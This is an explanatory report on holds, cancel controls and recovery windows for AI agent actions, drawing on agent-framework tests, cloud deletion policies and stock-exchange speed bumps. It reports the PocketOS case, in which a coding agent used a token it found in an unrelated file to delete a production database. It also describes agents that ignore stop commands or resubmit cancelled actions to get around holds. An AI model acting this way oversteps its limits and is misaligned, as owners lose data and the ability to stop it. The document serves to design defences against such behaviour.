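A ten-minute countdown doesn't help if the action runs after its owner has cancelled it, or if the stop command never takes effect, as happened with most of Yue's messages to OpenClaw. *Stop Means Stop*, a July 2026 preprint by Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher in London, tests the stop controls in six open-source agent frameworks. A framework is a software kit for building agents. It passes the model's requests to tools and supplies controls such as approval gates, cancel commands and time limits. Khan did not test countdowns, but they also depend on being able to hold and cancel an action.

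### Four ways a stop can fail

The main tests used no language model, so a model's behaviour could not affect the results. Each test was a small program that wrote a line to a log at the point where a real tool would have sent the email or taken the payment. Khan decided before each test what would count as a violation, so every test had a yes-or-no answer. He found four kinds of failure.

An action can run while a parallel one waits for approval. Suppose an agent decides in a single step to close a customer's account, which needs the owner's approval, and to email the customer that the account is closed. The framework holds the closure but sends the email at once. If the owner rejects the closure, the customer has already received a false message. A faster response from the owner wouldn't prevent this, because the email goes out before the framework can accept an answer. In 1,000 randomly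 generated workflows on the LangGraph framework, all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause, while none of the 363 actions that came after the request on its own branch did.

An action can run twice when a paused agent resumes. Suppose one step charges a card $40 and then asks the owner whether to ship the goods. When the owner says yes, LangGraph runs the whole step again and charges another $40. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, documents this behaviour and advises developers to put such actions after the pause, or to design them so that repeating them has no further effect. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on the company's forum, Setu objected that this forced developers to split one step into two.

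An action can finish even after it has been cancelled. If an owner cancels while an agent is uploading a folder to a public website, the software can report that the run has stopped even though the upload continues until it finishes. This happens when the upload tool runs on a separate thread that the framework cannot interrupt. In three of the frameworks Khan tested, the same tool stopped properly when it was written in an interruptible form. Whether cancelling works can therefore depend on how the tool was written, which the owner never sees.

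An action can also take effect after its timeout. For example, software might allow 30 seconds for a bank transfer and then report a timeout, but the transfer goes through at 35 seconds. Someone who thinks the transfer failed may send the money again.

| Framework | Parallel action runs during pause | Action runs twice on resume | Cancelled action still lands | Action lands after reported timeout |
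|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No; rejects time limits it cannot enforce |
| CrewAI | Has no gate before actions | Not tested | Yes | No; reports the timeout only after the action lands |

A "yes" means the failure occurred in at least one set-up. Khan claims that the controls do less than people would expect from their names. He does not call every failure a bug, since some may be deliberate design choices.

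### Tests with live models

Khan then ran four models on LangGraph to see whether they would trigger the first failure, which can happen only when a model requests a consequential action in the same turn as something else, such as a harmless lookup. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the action went ahead while the software was waiting for approval. This happened in 133 of GPT-4o's 300 runs, 56 runs with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. The action went ahead every time a model grouped its requests this way.

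The 18% rate doesn't describe ordinary use. Khan ran only three tasks, which he chose because they tended to trigger the failure. His test program also put the approval request on a parallel branch to the consequential action instead of before it. LangChain's documentation describes a tool that requests approval itself before it acts. That would probably have held the action, though anything else in the same step could still have gone ahead.

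On ordinary tasks the models mostly made their changes one at a time. Khan recorded GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. In the 71 turns where a model requested at least one change, it never requested a lookup in the same turn. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 such turns, and Claude never did. Khan therefore calls the gap latent.

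This protection depends on how the models usually behave, and it can disappear when the task changes. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs that required two separate changes, such as deploying software and notifying the team, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs.

All of this work is by one author, Khan, who also designed the repair he recommends. He has put his tests online for reviewers, and the framework results are simple enough for others to check. The evidence from real use is weaker. Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, but no user in those reports described a parallel action running while the user was still deciding.

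### A gate outside the agent

The proposed repair, SoundGate, is a separate program to which a tool must submit every action before taking it, along with the name of the run and a label for the action. SoundGate returns "release", "hold" or "refuse", and the tool acts only if the result is "release".

SoundGate applies four rules:

- It holds an action that needs approval until somebody decides.
- It keeps refusing an action that somebody has rejected.
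- It releases each labelled action only once per run.
- It refuses everything from a cancelled run, including late requests from tools that are still working.

LangGraph still runs the card-charging step twice, but SoundGate refuses the second charge because it has the same label as the first. When Khan sent the actions from the 1,200 live runs through SoundGate, none of them went ahead during the pause.

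The extra step takes little time. A typical request took about 53 microseconds on Khan's computer, or roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds when SoundGate saved its records to disk before answering. In 20 τ-bench conversations lasting 30 to 40 seconds each, SoundGate added about a millisecond per change and refused no legitimate changes.

Khan also tested a timer that rejects a held action if nobody decides in time. If the timer approved the action instead, the hold would become a countdown, which would need one more safeguard because SoundGate loses pending actions if it crashes. That is harmless with an approval gate, since the tool can submit the action again, but with a countdown the owner might believe that an announced action had run when it had been lost.

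The repair works only if the tools have no other route to the outside world. None of the four rules apply to a tool that acts without going through SoundGate, much as no delay applied when the PocketOS agent deleted a database through an unprotected route at the hosting company Railway. Searching the code for such tools helps but can miss some. It is more effective to have the operating system block all network connections from the tools except the one to SoundGate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error, and somebody notices and fixes it. Tools that do damage by writing to shared files need further restrictions, which Khan also demonstrates.

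### When the facts change during the wait

A hold can work correctly and still release an action that no longer makes sense. A time-of-check to time-of-use error occurs when a program checks a condition and acts on the result after the condition has changed. The term comes from operating systems, where an attacker might swap a file after a program checks it but before the program opens it. A delayed action can fail this way without an attacker, because prices, balances and stock levels can change during the hold.

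*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a literature review, counts only two papers on these errors in agents and names *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) as the first. Lilienthal and Hong took 66 tasks from an existing set covering banking, travel, Slack and office work. They judged by hand that 56 of them contained a check whose result could go out of date before the agent used it.

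Three defences were tested with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. Combining the check and the action into a single tool cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of completed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. Lilienthal and Hong had labelled far more of the plans vulnerable, 55 out of 66. The 12% probably counts only what the monitor detected, since 14% of those 55 plans is about 12% of all 66 tasks. If so, the improvement amounts to about three tasks. These figures also count opportunities for error rather than harm, and most checks are still correct two seconds later.

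The other paper, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested ten open-source web-browsing agents by deliberately changing pages while the agents worked. In one task, the agent was to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The page showed $500 while the agent was planning, then changed to $700 before it clicked. In other tasks, an item sold out or a pop-up covered the button. Every agent failed at least one type of test. Agents that selected a button by its identity in the page's code, instead of its position on the screen, often coped with pop-ups but still bought at the wrong price.

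An enforced delay makes this problem worse. A ten-minute countdown is about 350 times as long as the 1.7-second gap that Lilienthal and Hong set out to shorten. The delay has to be long enough for a person to respond, so the remedy is to check again when it ends. LangChain likewise advises rereading the price, stock or policy after a long approval pause, before making the change. SoundGate does not recheck, and Khan lists rechecking as outside the scope of his work.

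### Rechecking a payment

Suppose a company has $5,000 in its account at 9:00. Its agent checks the balance, queues a $4,000 payment to a supplier and starts a one-hour countdown. The owner reads the notice, sees that there is enough money and does nothing. At 9:20 a $2,500 rent payment goes out. If the software runs the stored payment at 10:00, the account will be $1,500 overdrawn, even though the agent's check and the owner's decision were both right at the time.

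To prevent this, the software should store the payment's conditions with the payment. The balance must be at least $4,000, the invoice must still be unpaid, and the supplier's bank details must match those in the notice. At 10:00 the software checks all three, finds only $2,500 in the account, holds the payment, and tells the owner why.

The browser defence that Jiang and colleagues propose is stricter. It monitors the page while the agent plans and cancels the action if it detects any relevant change to the content or layout, which reduces the unprotected gap to around a tenth of a second. This may suit a delay of a few seconds, but over an hour almost any account or inbox will change in some way, so a hold that cancelled at every change would rarely let an action through. For example, it would stop a $4,000 payment because the balance had fallen from $5,000 to $4,990, even though the account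 could still cover it.

The final check can go out of date too. Suppose two payments of $3,000 come due at the same moment. If the software checks both against the $5,000 balance before sending either, both pass, and the account is overdrawn by $1,000. The check and the payment need to happen as one operation, ideally at the bank, which can refuse a payment that the balance doesn't cover. Alternatively, the company could set the money aside when the agent queues each payment. The second payment would then fail as soon as the agent tried to queue it, but the company couldn't use the reserved money during the wait.

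If a check fails, the agent might change the action, for example by paying $2,000 now and the rest later. The countdown should then restart, as it should after any other change to an announced action. LangChain's documentation similarly requires a new job for a changed request when approvals are handled in an outside system.

### Requirements for a hold

A hold that an owner can rely on has to meet five requirements:

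- Software outside the agent must store the pending action and run the timer. The action then stays on hold if the agent crashes, loses part of its context or starts the same step again.
- The owner must be able to cancel from any device. The cancel button should go straight to the software holding the action, without passing through the agent's chat, and should also block whatever else the same run submits later.
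- Every route to the same effect must pass through the hold. One way to test this is to give the agent's tools a harmless target, such as a dummy file, and try to delete it by each available route while the hold is on.
- The software must check the action's conditions again at release, and a failed or impossible check must keep the action on hold. If the bank's balance service is down at 10:00, the payment waits.
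- The agent must not be able to edit the stored action, shorten the timer or approve its own request. SoundGate accepts a decision only if it carries a code made with a secret key, so the agent must have no access to that key.

The last requirement also has to cover repeated requests. If the owner cancels a deletion and the agent resubmits it under a new label, an approval gate still blocks it until the owner approves. But a countdown restarts, and the deletion goes through the first time the owner fails to notice. The software should therefore compare the effects of actions as well as their labels, and require approval for any action the owner has already cancelled.

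## Scheduled deletion and recovery windows in cloud services

Cloud providers, which rent out computing and storage over the internet, often let customers recover deleted resources for days or weeks. A countdown relies entirely on a notice to warn people, but a deleted resource usually stops working at once, so people can discover a mistaken deletion even if they miss the notice. For example, users soon complain when a website loses its database.

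### How scheduled deletion works

Railway, which hosts websites and databases, has a 48-hour window for volumes. A volume is a virtual disk, which might hold a company's customer records. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes the steps:

1. The software records a deletion time 48 hours away.
2. It emails the administrators so that they can step in.
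3. It waits until somebody cancels or the 48 hours run out.
4. If somebody has cancelled, it clears the deletion time and restores the volume. Otherwise, it destroys the data.

If an error interrupts this process, the software clears the deletion time and reports the failure, which makes the data more likely to survive. But the published code deletes the volume immediately if a request doesn't ask for a delay, or doesn't identify the user and the set of changes it belongs to. It would be safer to wait when information is missing.

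Amazon's cloud service, AWS, makes customers wait at least a week to delete an encryption key. Once the key is gone, the data encrypted with it is usually unreadable for good, and AWS keeps no record of what that data is. AWS disables the key during the wait, and customers can set up an alarm for any attempt to use it. If a payroll program sets off the alarm on the third day, the key is evidently still needed, and the customer can cancel the deletion.

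The table below compares this window with others. The figures for AWS secrets, which are stored passwords and access keys, come from AWS's *DeleteSecret*. Azure Key Vault is Microsoft's store for secrets and encryption keys. A Google Cloud project contains everything that belongs to one application, according to Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*. Google Cloud's *Soft delete* covers stored files.

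| Resource | Minimum | Default | Maximum | Can anyone skip the window? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS encryption key | 7 days | 30 days | 30 days | No |
| AWS secret | 7 days | 30 days | 30 days | Yes, with an extra setting in the delete request |
| Azure Key Vault | 7 days | 90 days | 90 days | Yes, with a separate permission, unless purge protection is on |
| Google Cloud project | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | No, but some of its contents may go sooner |
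| Google Cloud Storage file | 7 days | 7 days | 90 days | Not once the file is deleted, but owners can switch the window off beforehand |
| Railway volume | 48 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours | No, since a change in April 2026 |

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that an AI agent had deleted the production database that the company's customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, it had a routine task in a staging environment, which is kept separate for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume.

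To do so, it needed an access token, a kind of password for programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent used it to send one command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions. Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and by Crane's account the deletion took nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only staging.

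If somebody had deleted the volume on Railway's website, the company would have kept the data for 48 hours. Abdelwahab acknowledged in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the API had no such window. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, well within the 48 hours the website would have allowed, but more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

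On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

The source of the restored data is less clear. Crane had said that Railway kept the backups on the same volume, so the agent's command deleted them too. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* mentions one three-month-old backup that apparently survived. Abdelwahab says the command made the backups "look unavailable" on Railway's website. He adds that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for all customers, but he doesn't say which copy Railway restored. If PocketOS got everything back, the copy must have been much newer than that three-month-old backup.

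Another Railway customer had already lost a production volume through the same API command on 13 April. antjanlaban (2026) explained in *Postgress volume lost* that a database would not start because two volumes were attached in the same place, and that the customer deleted the wrong one. The post does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made on the website. The reply did not mention disaster backups, and the thread closed automatically with no sign that the customer recovered the data.

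So at least one Railway employee knew about the gap before the PocketOS deletion, and the API documentation warned that the command was permanent. A warning helps only the people and agents who read it, and PocketOS's agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation.

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, a faulty script or an agent can no longer destroy a volume's data with one request. Abdelwahab says Railway also began delaying the deletion of the backups.

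### What a recovery window leaves exposed

Even with a 48-hour window, PocketOS's database would have gone offline immediately, and the rental firms would have had to manage without it until someone restored it.

Restoring a resource also takes time and manual work. Google Cloud warns that services in a restored project can take up to 36 hours to become fully functional, so an owner who notices a deletion within an hour could still face a day and a half of disruption. The owner also has to reconnect billing by hand. Restoring an Azure key vault doesn't bring back the access rights that people and programs had to it, so someone has to set them up again.

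Some parts of a restored project may still not work. In *Cloud Run europe-west1 deployments failing with "Project has been deleted"* (2026), a Google customer attributed the failures to an accidental deletion in June. The customer had restored the project within hours, and its existing programs ran normally, but Google refused to install new versions in one region because its systems still treated the project as deleted.

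Other failures appear too late to cancel the deletion. After somebody schedules an AWS encryption key for deletion, a program that has already unlocked its data may keep working until it next needs the key. If it needs the key only when its server restarts, and the server runs for two months without restarting, a 30-day window will end before anyone sees a problem.

Some encryption keys come in pairs, with a public key for encrypting messages and a private one for reading them. People who have downloaded the public key can keep using it after the owner deletes the pair, with no warning that nobody will be able to read their messages. AWS's alarms can't detect their use of the key.

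The contents of a deleted resource can also have a shorter recovery window than the resource itself. Google keeps a deleted project for 30 days but may destroy its stored files after seven. In *Cloud storage bucket recovery after deleting a project*, Arine described deleting a project that seemed unused, then finding two weeks later that people were still viewing many of its pictures. Arine restored the project, but this did not bring back the bucket, the container that held the pictures.

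Files in Google Cloud Storage have their own recovery window, but an owner can't use it after deleting the whole project. Google therefore recommends keeping copies of important files in a different project. Railway's *Backups* documentation page still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

A recovery window for deleted volumes doesn't help when an agent erases a database's contents but leaves the volume in place. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway customer docrocket-mad described losing production data in this way when a database command removed it. The dashboard had no backup, so the customer asked Railway to check the disaster backups it had described after the PocketOS deletion. Google Cloud Storage's window is broader because it also preserves overwritten files.

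### Misread deletions and failed restorations

A deleted resource still exists during its recovery window, which can confuse the people and agents managing it. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported that Railway's tools confirmed a volume's deletion but continued to list it. The customer assumed that the deletion had failed and tried again several times, but the first attempt had worked and the volume was in its 48-hour recovery window. The success message hadn't mentioned the window, and the volume didn't appear on the website because it was no longer attached to a service.

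alfer-svg (2026), in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, made the same mistake in August and went further. The customer attached the volume to a temporary service, deleted that service and finally asked Railway's staff to remove the volume by force. A live production volume with a similar name was in the same project. An agent that misread a pending deletion might also try more drastic commands, with a risk of hitting the wrong volume.

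A clearer message would probably prevent much of this. meirelon suggested "queued for deletion", with a note that Railway retains the volume for 48 hours. For agents, the reply should also include the exact deadline and the command that cancels the deletion, so an agent that deletes a volume by mistake can tell its owner how to undo it.

Users can also mistake another fault for a deletion. In *Restore deleted PostgreSQL volume within 48-hour window*, prabhuthedev03 (2026) urgently asked Railway to restore a volume that was still in place. Railway had no record of deleting it, and the database was failing because its disk was full.

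Restoration can fail because customers use the wrong procedure. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a Railway customer found an accidentally deleted volume in the list and attached it to a service. The command-line tool reported success and listed the volume as "Ready", but nobody could open the files. Railway's automated support later said the customer should have used the restoration link in an email to the administrators. By then the data was gone, though it was only development data.

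egartei5, in *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, had more luck with attaching a volume, and the customer's website was working again. But the volume was still due for permanent deletion on 12 August, and the reply was again to use the emailed link. Anyone who took the working website as proof of recovery would have lost the database a second time.

The restore link in the email did not always work either. In *Cannot restore my volume*, injung got no response from the link but restored the volume from the website's activity feed. In *Volume restore button not working*, the link opened the customer's project instead of restoring the volume, then worked after several more attempts. An agent that manages its owner's inbox, as OpenClaw did for Yue, could also archive the email before the owner saw it.

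Backups can fail in similar ways. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, mycal2 reported that restoring a backup left the live database empty. A Railway employee replied that the company had seen a few such reports.

Customers who restore a volume without trouble have little reason to post, so these threads don't show how often restoration fails. They are still a good reason to test the recovery window before relying on it, by deleting and restoring an unimportant volume, then opening the restored files and checking that no deletion is still pending.

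### What it costs to keep deleted data

Google charges for deleted files until their recovery window ends, which can be expensive for software that constantly creates and deletes temporary files. If a program deletes one terabyte a day, the customer pays to store about seven terabytes of deleted data at any time with a seven-day window, or about 90 with a 90-day window. Instaclustr, which runs databases for other companies, switched off Google's window for its storage because it considered the feature unnecessary and the charges an extra burden on customers.

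As a narrower solution, Google suggests storing temporary files in a separate bucket with no recovery window. An agent could then delete those files permanently, while important files stay recoverable.

Charges during the recovery window vary by provider. AWS keeps deleted secrets for free, but Google Cloud's *Shut down and restore a project with Oracle resources* explains that billing for Oracle databases continues after the customer deletes a project. Customers can stop the charges by deleting the databases first, but then they can't recover them.

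A pending deletion can also block new work. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway customer on the free plan deleted an OpenClaw installation and could not set up a new one, because the old volume still counted towards the storage limit. The customer had no way to end the window early. Google likewise counts a deleted project towards the customer's quota until the window ends.

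Deleting a resource can also make its name unavailable. The name of a deleted Azure key vault stays reserved for up to 90 days, so software that expects a vault with that name can't simply create a new one. Google never allows anyone to reuse the ID of a fully deleted project.

Sometimes the owner has good reason to want data destroyed quickly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, in certain circumstances, to have their personal data erased without undue delay. Companies normally have a month to act on a request, so a 90-day recovery window on customer files could outlast the deadline. A client ending a contract might ask a company to destroy the client's files the same day. A company using Railway could not do this by deleting the volume alone, since Railway told alfer-svg that even its staff could not shorten the 48-hour window.

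### Force-delete options and purge protection

Providers have dealt with these drawbacks partly by letting customers skip the window. In August 2018, AWS introduced a setting, ForceDeleteWithoutRecovery, that deletes a secret with no chance of recovery (AWS, 2018). It was meant for automated jobs that delete and recreate secrets, which the usual wait of at least seven days would interrupt.

AWS's documentation lists the same required permission for ordinary and forced deletions, so an agent that can schedule a deletion can also make it permanent unless an administrator adds a rule against it. It might do so while trying to solve a harmless problem. For example, an agent might delete a secret and then find that it can't create a replacement because the old name is still reserved. If it looks for a solution, it may find the help page on which AWS recommends the force-delete setting.

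In Azure, deleting a secret starts a recovery window. Destroying the secret before the window ends requires a second command, called a purge, which has its own permission. A company can let an agent delete secrets but reserve purging for a trusted employee. The agent can still cause an outage by deleting a secret, but it can't destroy the secret before the window ends.

Purge protection blocks early purges for everyone. Once a customer turns it on, neither administrators nor Microsoft can turn it off or override it, according to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection*. Even an agent with full administrator rights, or an owner who wants to purge sooner, has to wait out the recovery window. Purge protection is off by default, so customers have to turn it on before anything goes wrong.

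Google Cloud Storage offers a weaker guarantee. Nobody can purge a deleted file early, and later changes to the bucket's settings don't shorten the time Google keeps it. But an agent with permission to change those settings could set the window to zero, wait about 30 seconds for the change to take effect, and delete the files permanently. To prevent this, an operator has to deny the agent permission both to change the settings and to delete the whole project.

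Google offers a lock for projects, called a lien, that blocks deletion until somebody removes it. Because the project keeps running, a lien prevents an outage as well as data loss. It works only if the agent lacks permission to remove it.

The training-data company Roboflow now keeps deleted projects in a Trash folder for 30 days, including those deleted through its API. Users can also empty the Trash to delete projects immediately, according to Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*. As with Gmail's Trash, the window protects against an agent only if the agent can't empty the Trash itself.

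## Speed bumps and trading pauses on financial exchanges

Financial exchanges also delay computer programs, using speed bumps and trading pauses. A speed bump is a fixed delay, usually under a few milliseconds, that an exchange adds to incoming orders. A trading pause halts trading for seconds or minutes after a sharp price move. Economists have measured the effects of both.

### The IEX speed bump

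IEX, a US stock exchange, delays incoming orders by sending them through a coil of optical fibre. The whole route, including the coil, takes 350 microseconds. In 2024, IEX moved its main data centre and lengthened the coil from 38 miles (61 km) to 44 miles (71 km) to keep the delay the same, according to IEX's *The Speed Bump*.

The delay protects resting orders, which wait on the exchange until somebody accepts their price. With a pegged order, the exchange adjusts that price automatically to follow the best prices in the wider market. Without the delay, a fast trader could reach the order after the market moves but before the exchange has adjusted the price. The prices IEX receives from other exchanges don't go through the coil, and IEX can reprice pegged orders at once, so it usually updates them before the trader's order arrives.

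Suppose the best offer to buy a share is $10.00 and the best offer to sell is $10.02. An investor has a pegged order on IEX to buy 1,000 shares at the midpoint, $10.01. Then both prices drop by two cents on another exchange:

- At 0 microseconds, the prices drop, and the new midpoint is $9.99.
- At 100 microseconds, a fast trader's computer learns of the drop and sends IEX an order to sell 1,000 shares at $10.01.
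- At 150 microseconds, the order enters the speed bump.
- At 250 microseconds, IEX learns of the drop and moves the investor's order to $9.99.
- At 500 microseconds, the trader's order leaves the speed bump and finds no buyer at $10.01.

Without the speed bump, the trader would have sold the shares at 150 microseconds for $10.01 each and could have bought them back elsewhere for $10.00, for a profit of $10. The investor would have paid $20 more in total than at the new midpoint price.

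A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to something on a screen, roughly 700 times as long as this delay. IEX's co-founder Don Bollerman, in *A NYSE Speed Bump You Weren't Aware Of*, compares the delay to a thousandth of the blink of an eye. The speed bump works because the exchange's software already has a rule for what to do with the time. A similar delay on an agent's actions would leave time for a quick automatic check, such as SoundGate's, which typically took 53 microseconds, but not for an owner to read a notice.

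IEX also uses the delay to run a formula called the Signal, which predicts when a price is about to change. When the Signal turns on, it stays on for two milliseconds or until the price changes, and IEX moves certain resting orders to a more cautious price. This lets the exchange protect an order slightly before the market has finished moving.

The delay would be less useful if some orders could avoid it. While applying to become an exchange, IEX redesigned its router, the software that sends customers' orders to other exchanges. The SEC's order on the application describes the new design, which delays IEX's router by the same 350 microseconds as an outside firm's.

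### Who can act during the delay

Delaying everyone equally would not have helped the investor. If IEX's price update also took an extra 350 microseconds, it would arrive at 600 microseconds, still after the trader's order at 500. Economists call a speed bump symmetric if it delays all messages equally and asymmetric if it exempts some. IEX's is often described as symmetric, but *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* (Aramian and Comerton-Forde, 2023), a review of the research, classifies it as asymmetric because the exchange can reprice pegged orders without delay.

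Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, tested both kinds in a laboratory. They put 56 management students in groups of three for 32 rounds of trading. In each round, the first student whose order reached the market made a profit of 100 experimental coins, unless a computerised market maker (a trader that continually offers to buy and sell) had already withdrawn its out-of-date price. Before each round, the students received 10 or 20 coins, which they could keep or spend on a faster connection.

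Without a speed bump, students spent 75% of these coins on speed. A symmetric speed bump made no difference, because it left the order of arrival unchanged. An asymmetric one, which let the market maker withdraw its price without delay, reduced spending on speed by a fifth. The students still had a reason to pay for speed because they were also racing one another. Longer asymmetric delays reduced spending further, while randomising the delay had no clear effect. The delays lasted seconds instead of microseconds and the traders were students, so the direction of these results is more informative than their size.

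The same logic applies to stopping an agent, whose owner gains time only if the cancel command skips the delay.

The evidence from real exchanges varies with the design of the speed bump. Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, studied how IEX became a national exchange in stages, with stocks moving over in alphabetical order. A company's place in the alphabet has little to do with how its shares trade, so Hu could compare stocks that had moved with stocks that had not yet moved.

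After IEX became an exchange, trading costs fell on average, and fell more for stocks that had often traded there. Adverse selection, the loss from trading with someone who has better information, also declined. Price discovery, or how well prices reflect new information, improved on average. But for stocks that had often traded on IEX, each price change became more closely related to the one before, which can be a sign of less efficient price adjustment. IEX had used a speed bump since 2013, before it was an exchange, so some of these effects may come from its new legal status rather than the delay.

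Results were less encouraging at TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange that introduced a random delay of one to three milliseconds for almost all orders in September 2015. Traders could avoid the delay by paying a higher fee and placing large resting orders, usually of at least 500 shares. They could also cancel these orders without delay.

Suppose a pension fund wants 5,000 shares. A fast trader is offering 1,000 on Alpha, and other sellers are offering 4,000 on other exchanges. The fund sends orders to all the exchanges at once. Its orders on the other exchanges go through first, and the fast trader sees that somebody is buying heavily. The trader withdraws the offer on Alpha while the fund's order is still waiting in Alpha's speed bump. The fund gets only 4,000 shares and may have to pay more for the rest.

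Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that once orders began arriving on any exchange, about two-thirds of the shares displayed on Alpha were withdrawn without trading, compared with 15% before the change. Fast traders on Alpha earned more. Across the Canadian market, the spread between the best buying and selling prices widened by about 0.2 cents, which made immediate trades more expensive.

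Alpha also changed its fees that day. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues compared Alpha with an exchange that had the same fee structure but no speed bump, and they attribute the fast traders' extra profit to the delay. In their review, Aramian and Comerton-Forde report that a later study by Anderson and colleagues found that Alpha's redesign had a neutral or slightly positive effect on the whole market. They conclude that the market-wide evidence is unsettled, partly because the exchanges studied were small.

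On IEX, the exchange uses the delay to reprice an investor's order under a fixed rule, whereas on Alpha only traders with fast computers can use it, at the expense of slower ones. This difference probably explains much of the contrast between Hu's results and those of Chen and colleagues.

### The five-second halt of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the Flash Crash. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and shares, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash* and add their own analysis of the trading records.

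The crash began in the E-mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, through an automated program. As a kind of rate limit, the program aimed to sell 9% of the total number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

This limit rose as conditions got worse. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The extra volume made the fund's program sell faster, although there were few new buyers. A rate limit for agents could fail in the same way if it were set as a percentage of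 recent activity, because an agent stuck in a loop would raise its own limit.

By 2:45:28 p.m., the E-mini had fallen about 5% in four and a half minutes, and buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. Craig Donohue, then chief executive of CME, which runs the E-mini market, reported in *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010) that the price fell its final 12.75 points in about half a second, including six points in the last five milliseconds. Stop orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a level the owner has chosen, caused that last drop. Each sale can push the price low enough to set off the next stop order.

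CME's software was set to pause trading for five seconds if stop orders were about to move the E-mini's price by more than six points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. An auction then combined the waiting orders to find a single price at which to reopen. On 6 May the E-mini reopened at 1,056.75, slightly above the low of 1,056, and rose to 1,097 within three minutes.

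Five seconds gave trading programs plenty of time to notice the low price, recalculate and send new buy orders. An alert trader might have cancelled an order, but the pause was too short for a person to find out why the market was falling. The auction also matched incoming sell orders with all the waiting buyers together, instead of letting them use up the few remaining buyers one by one. This helped anyone whose stop order had not yet gone through, since an immediate sale might have fetched a very poor price.

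The program that had started the selling continued after the pause, until 2:51 p.m. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. So the recovery did not require every program to change its behavior, and new buyers may have been enough.

Donohue credits the pause with stabilising the market, though CME had an interest in that explanation. The timing supports him, because the fall ended exactly when the pause began. However, a fund that tracks the same index began to recover at about the same moment without a pause of its own. Traders in that fund may have been following the E-mini, or the selling may have been nearly over. The market also remained fragile. Spreads soon returned to normal, but buyers and sellers were offering to trade far fewer contracts than before, according to FIA's *Special Report CFTC and SEC Hold First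 Meeting Joint Advisory Committee*.

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consultancy Accenture at 2:46:10, but other exchanges did not have to do the same. Orders went to them instead, and at 2:47:54 somebody sold Accenture shares for one cent each. Donohue blames the lack of a common rule. Railway's API had a similar gap before the PocketOS deletion.

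Some trading firms also had their own automatic pauses, which made the problem worse. Their systems stopped trading when prices moved sharply, and staff then had to decide whether the prices were real and whether it was safe to resume. One firm's withdrawal does little harm, but when many firms withdraw at once, few buyers are left.

After the market closed, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. level. Someone who had sold a share at half its earlier price did not qualify. The possibility of cancellation also discouraged trading that day, because a firm that bought cheap shares and sold them elsewhere risked having only the first trade cancelled, leaving it without the shares it had sold.

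### Current trading pauses in the United States

Regulators began introducing coordinated pauses for single stocks the following month. Under the current rules, set out in the SEC's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, each stock has a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For many stocks, the band extends 5%, 10% or 20% either side of that average, depending on the stock's price and type. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading pauses.

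Larger pauses cover the whole market and depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close.

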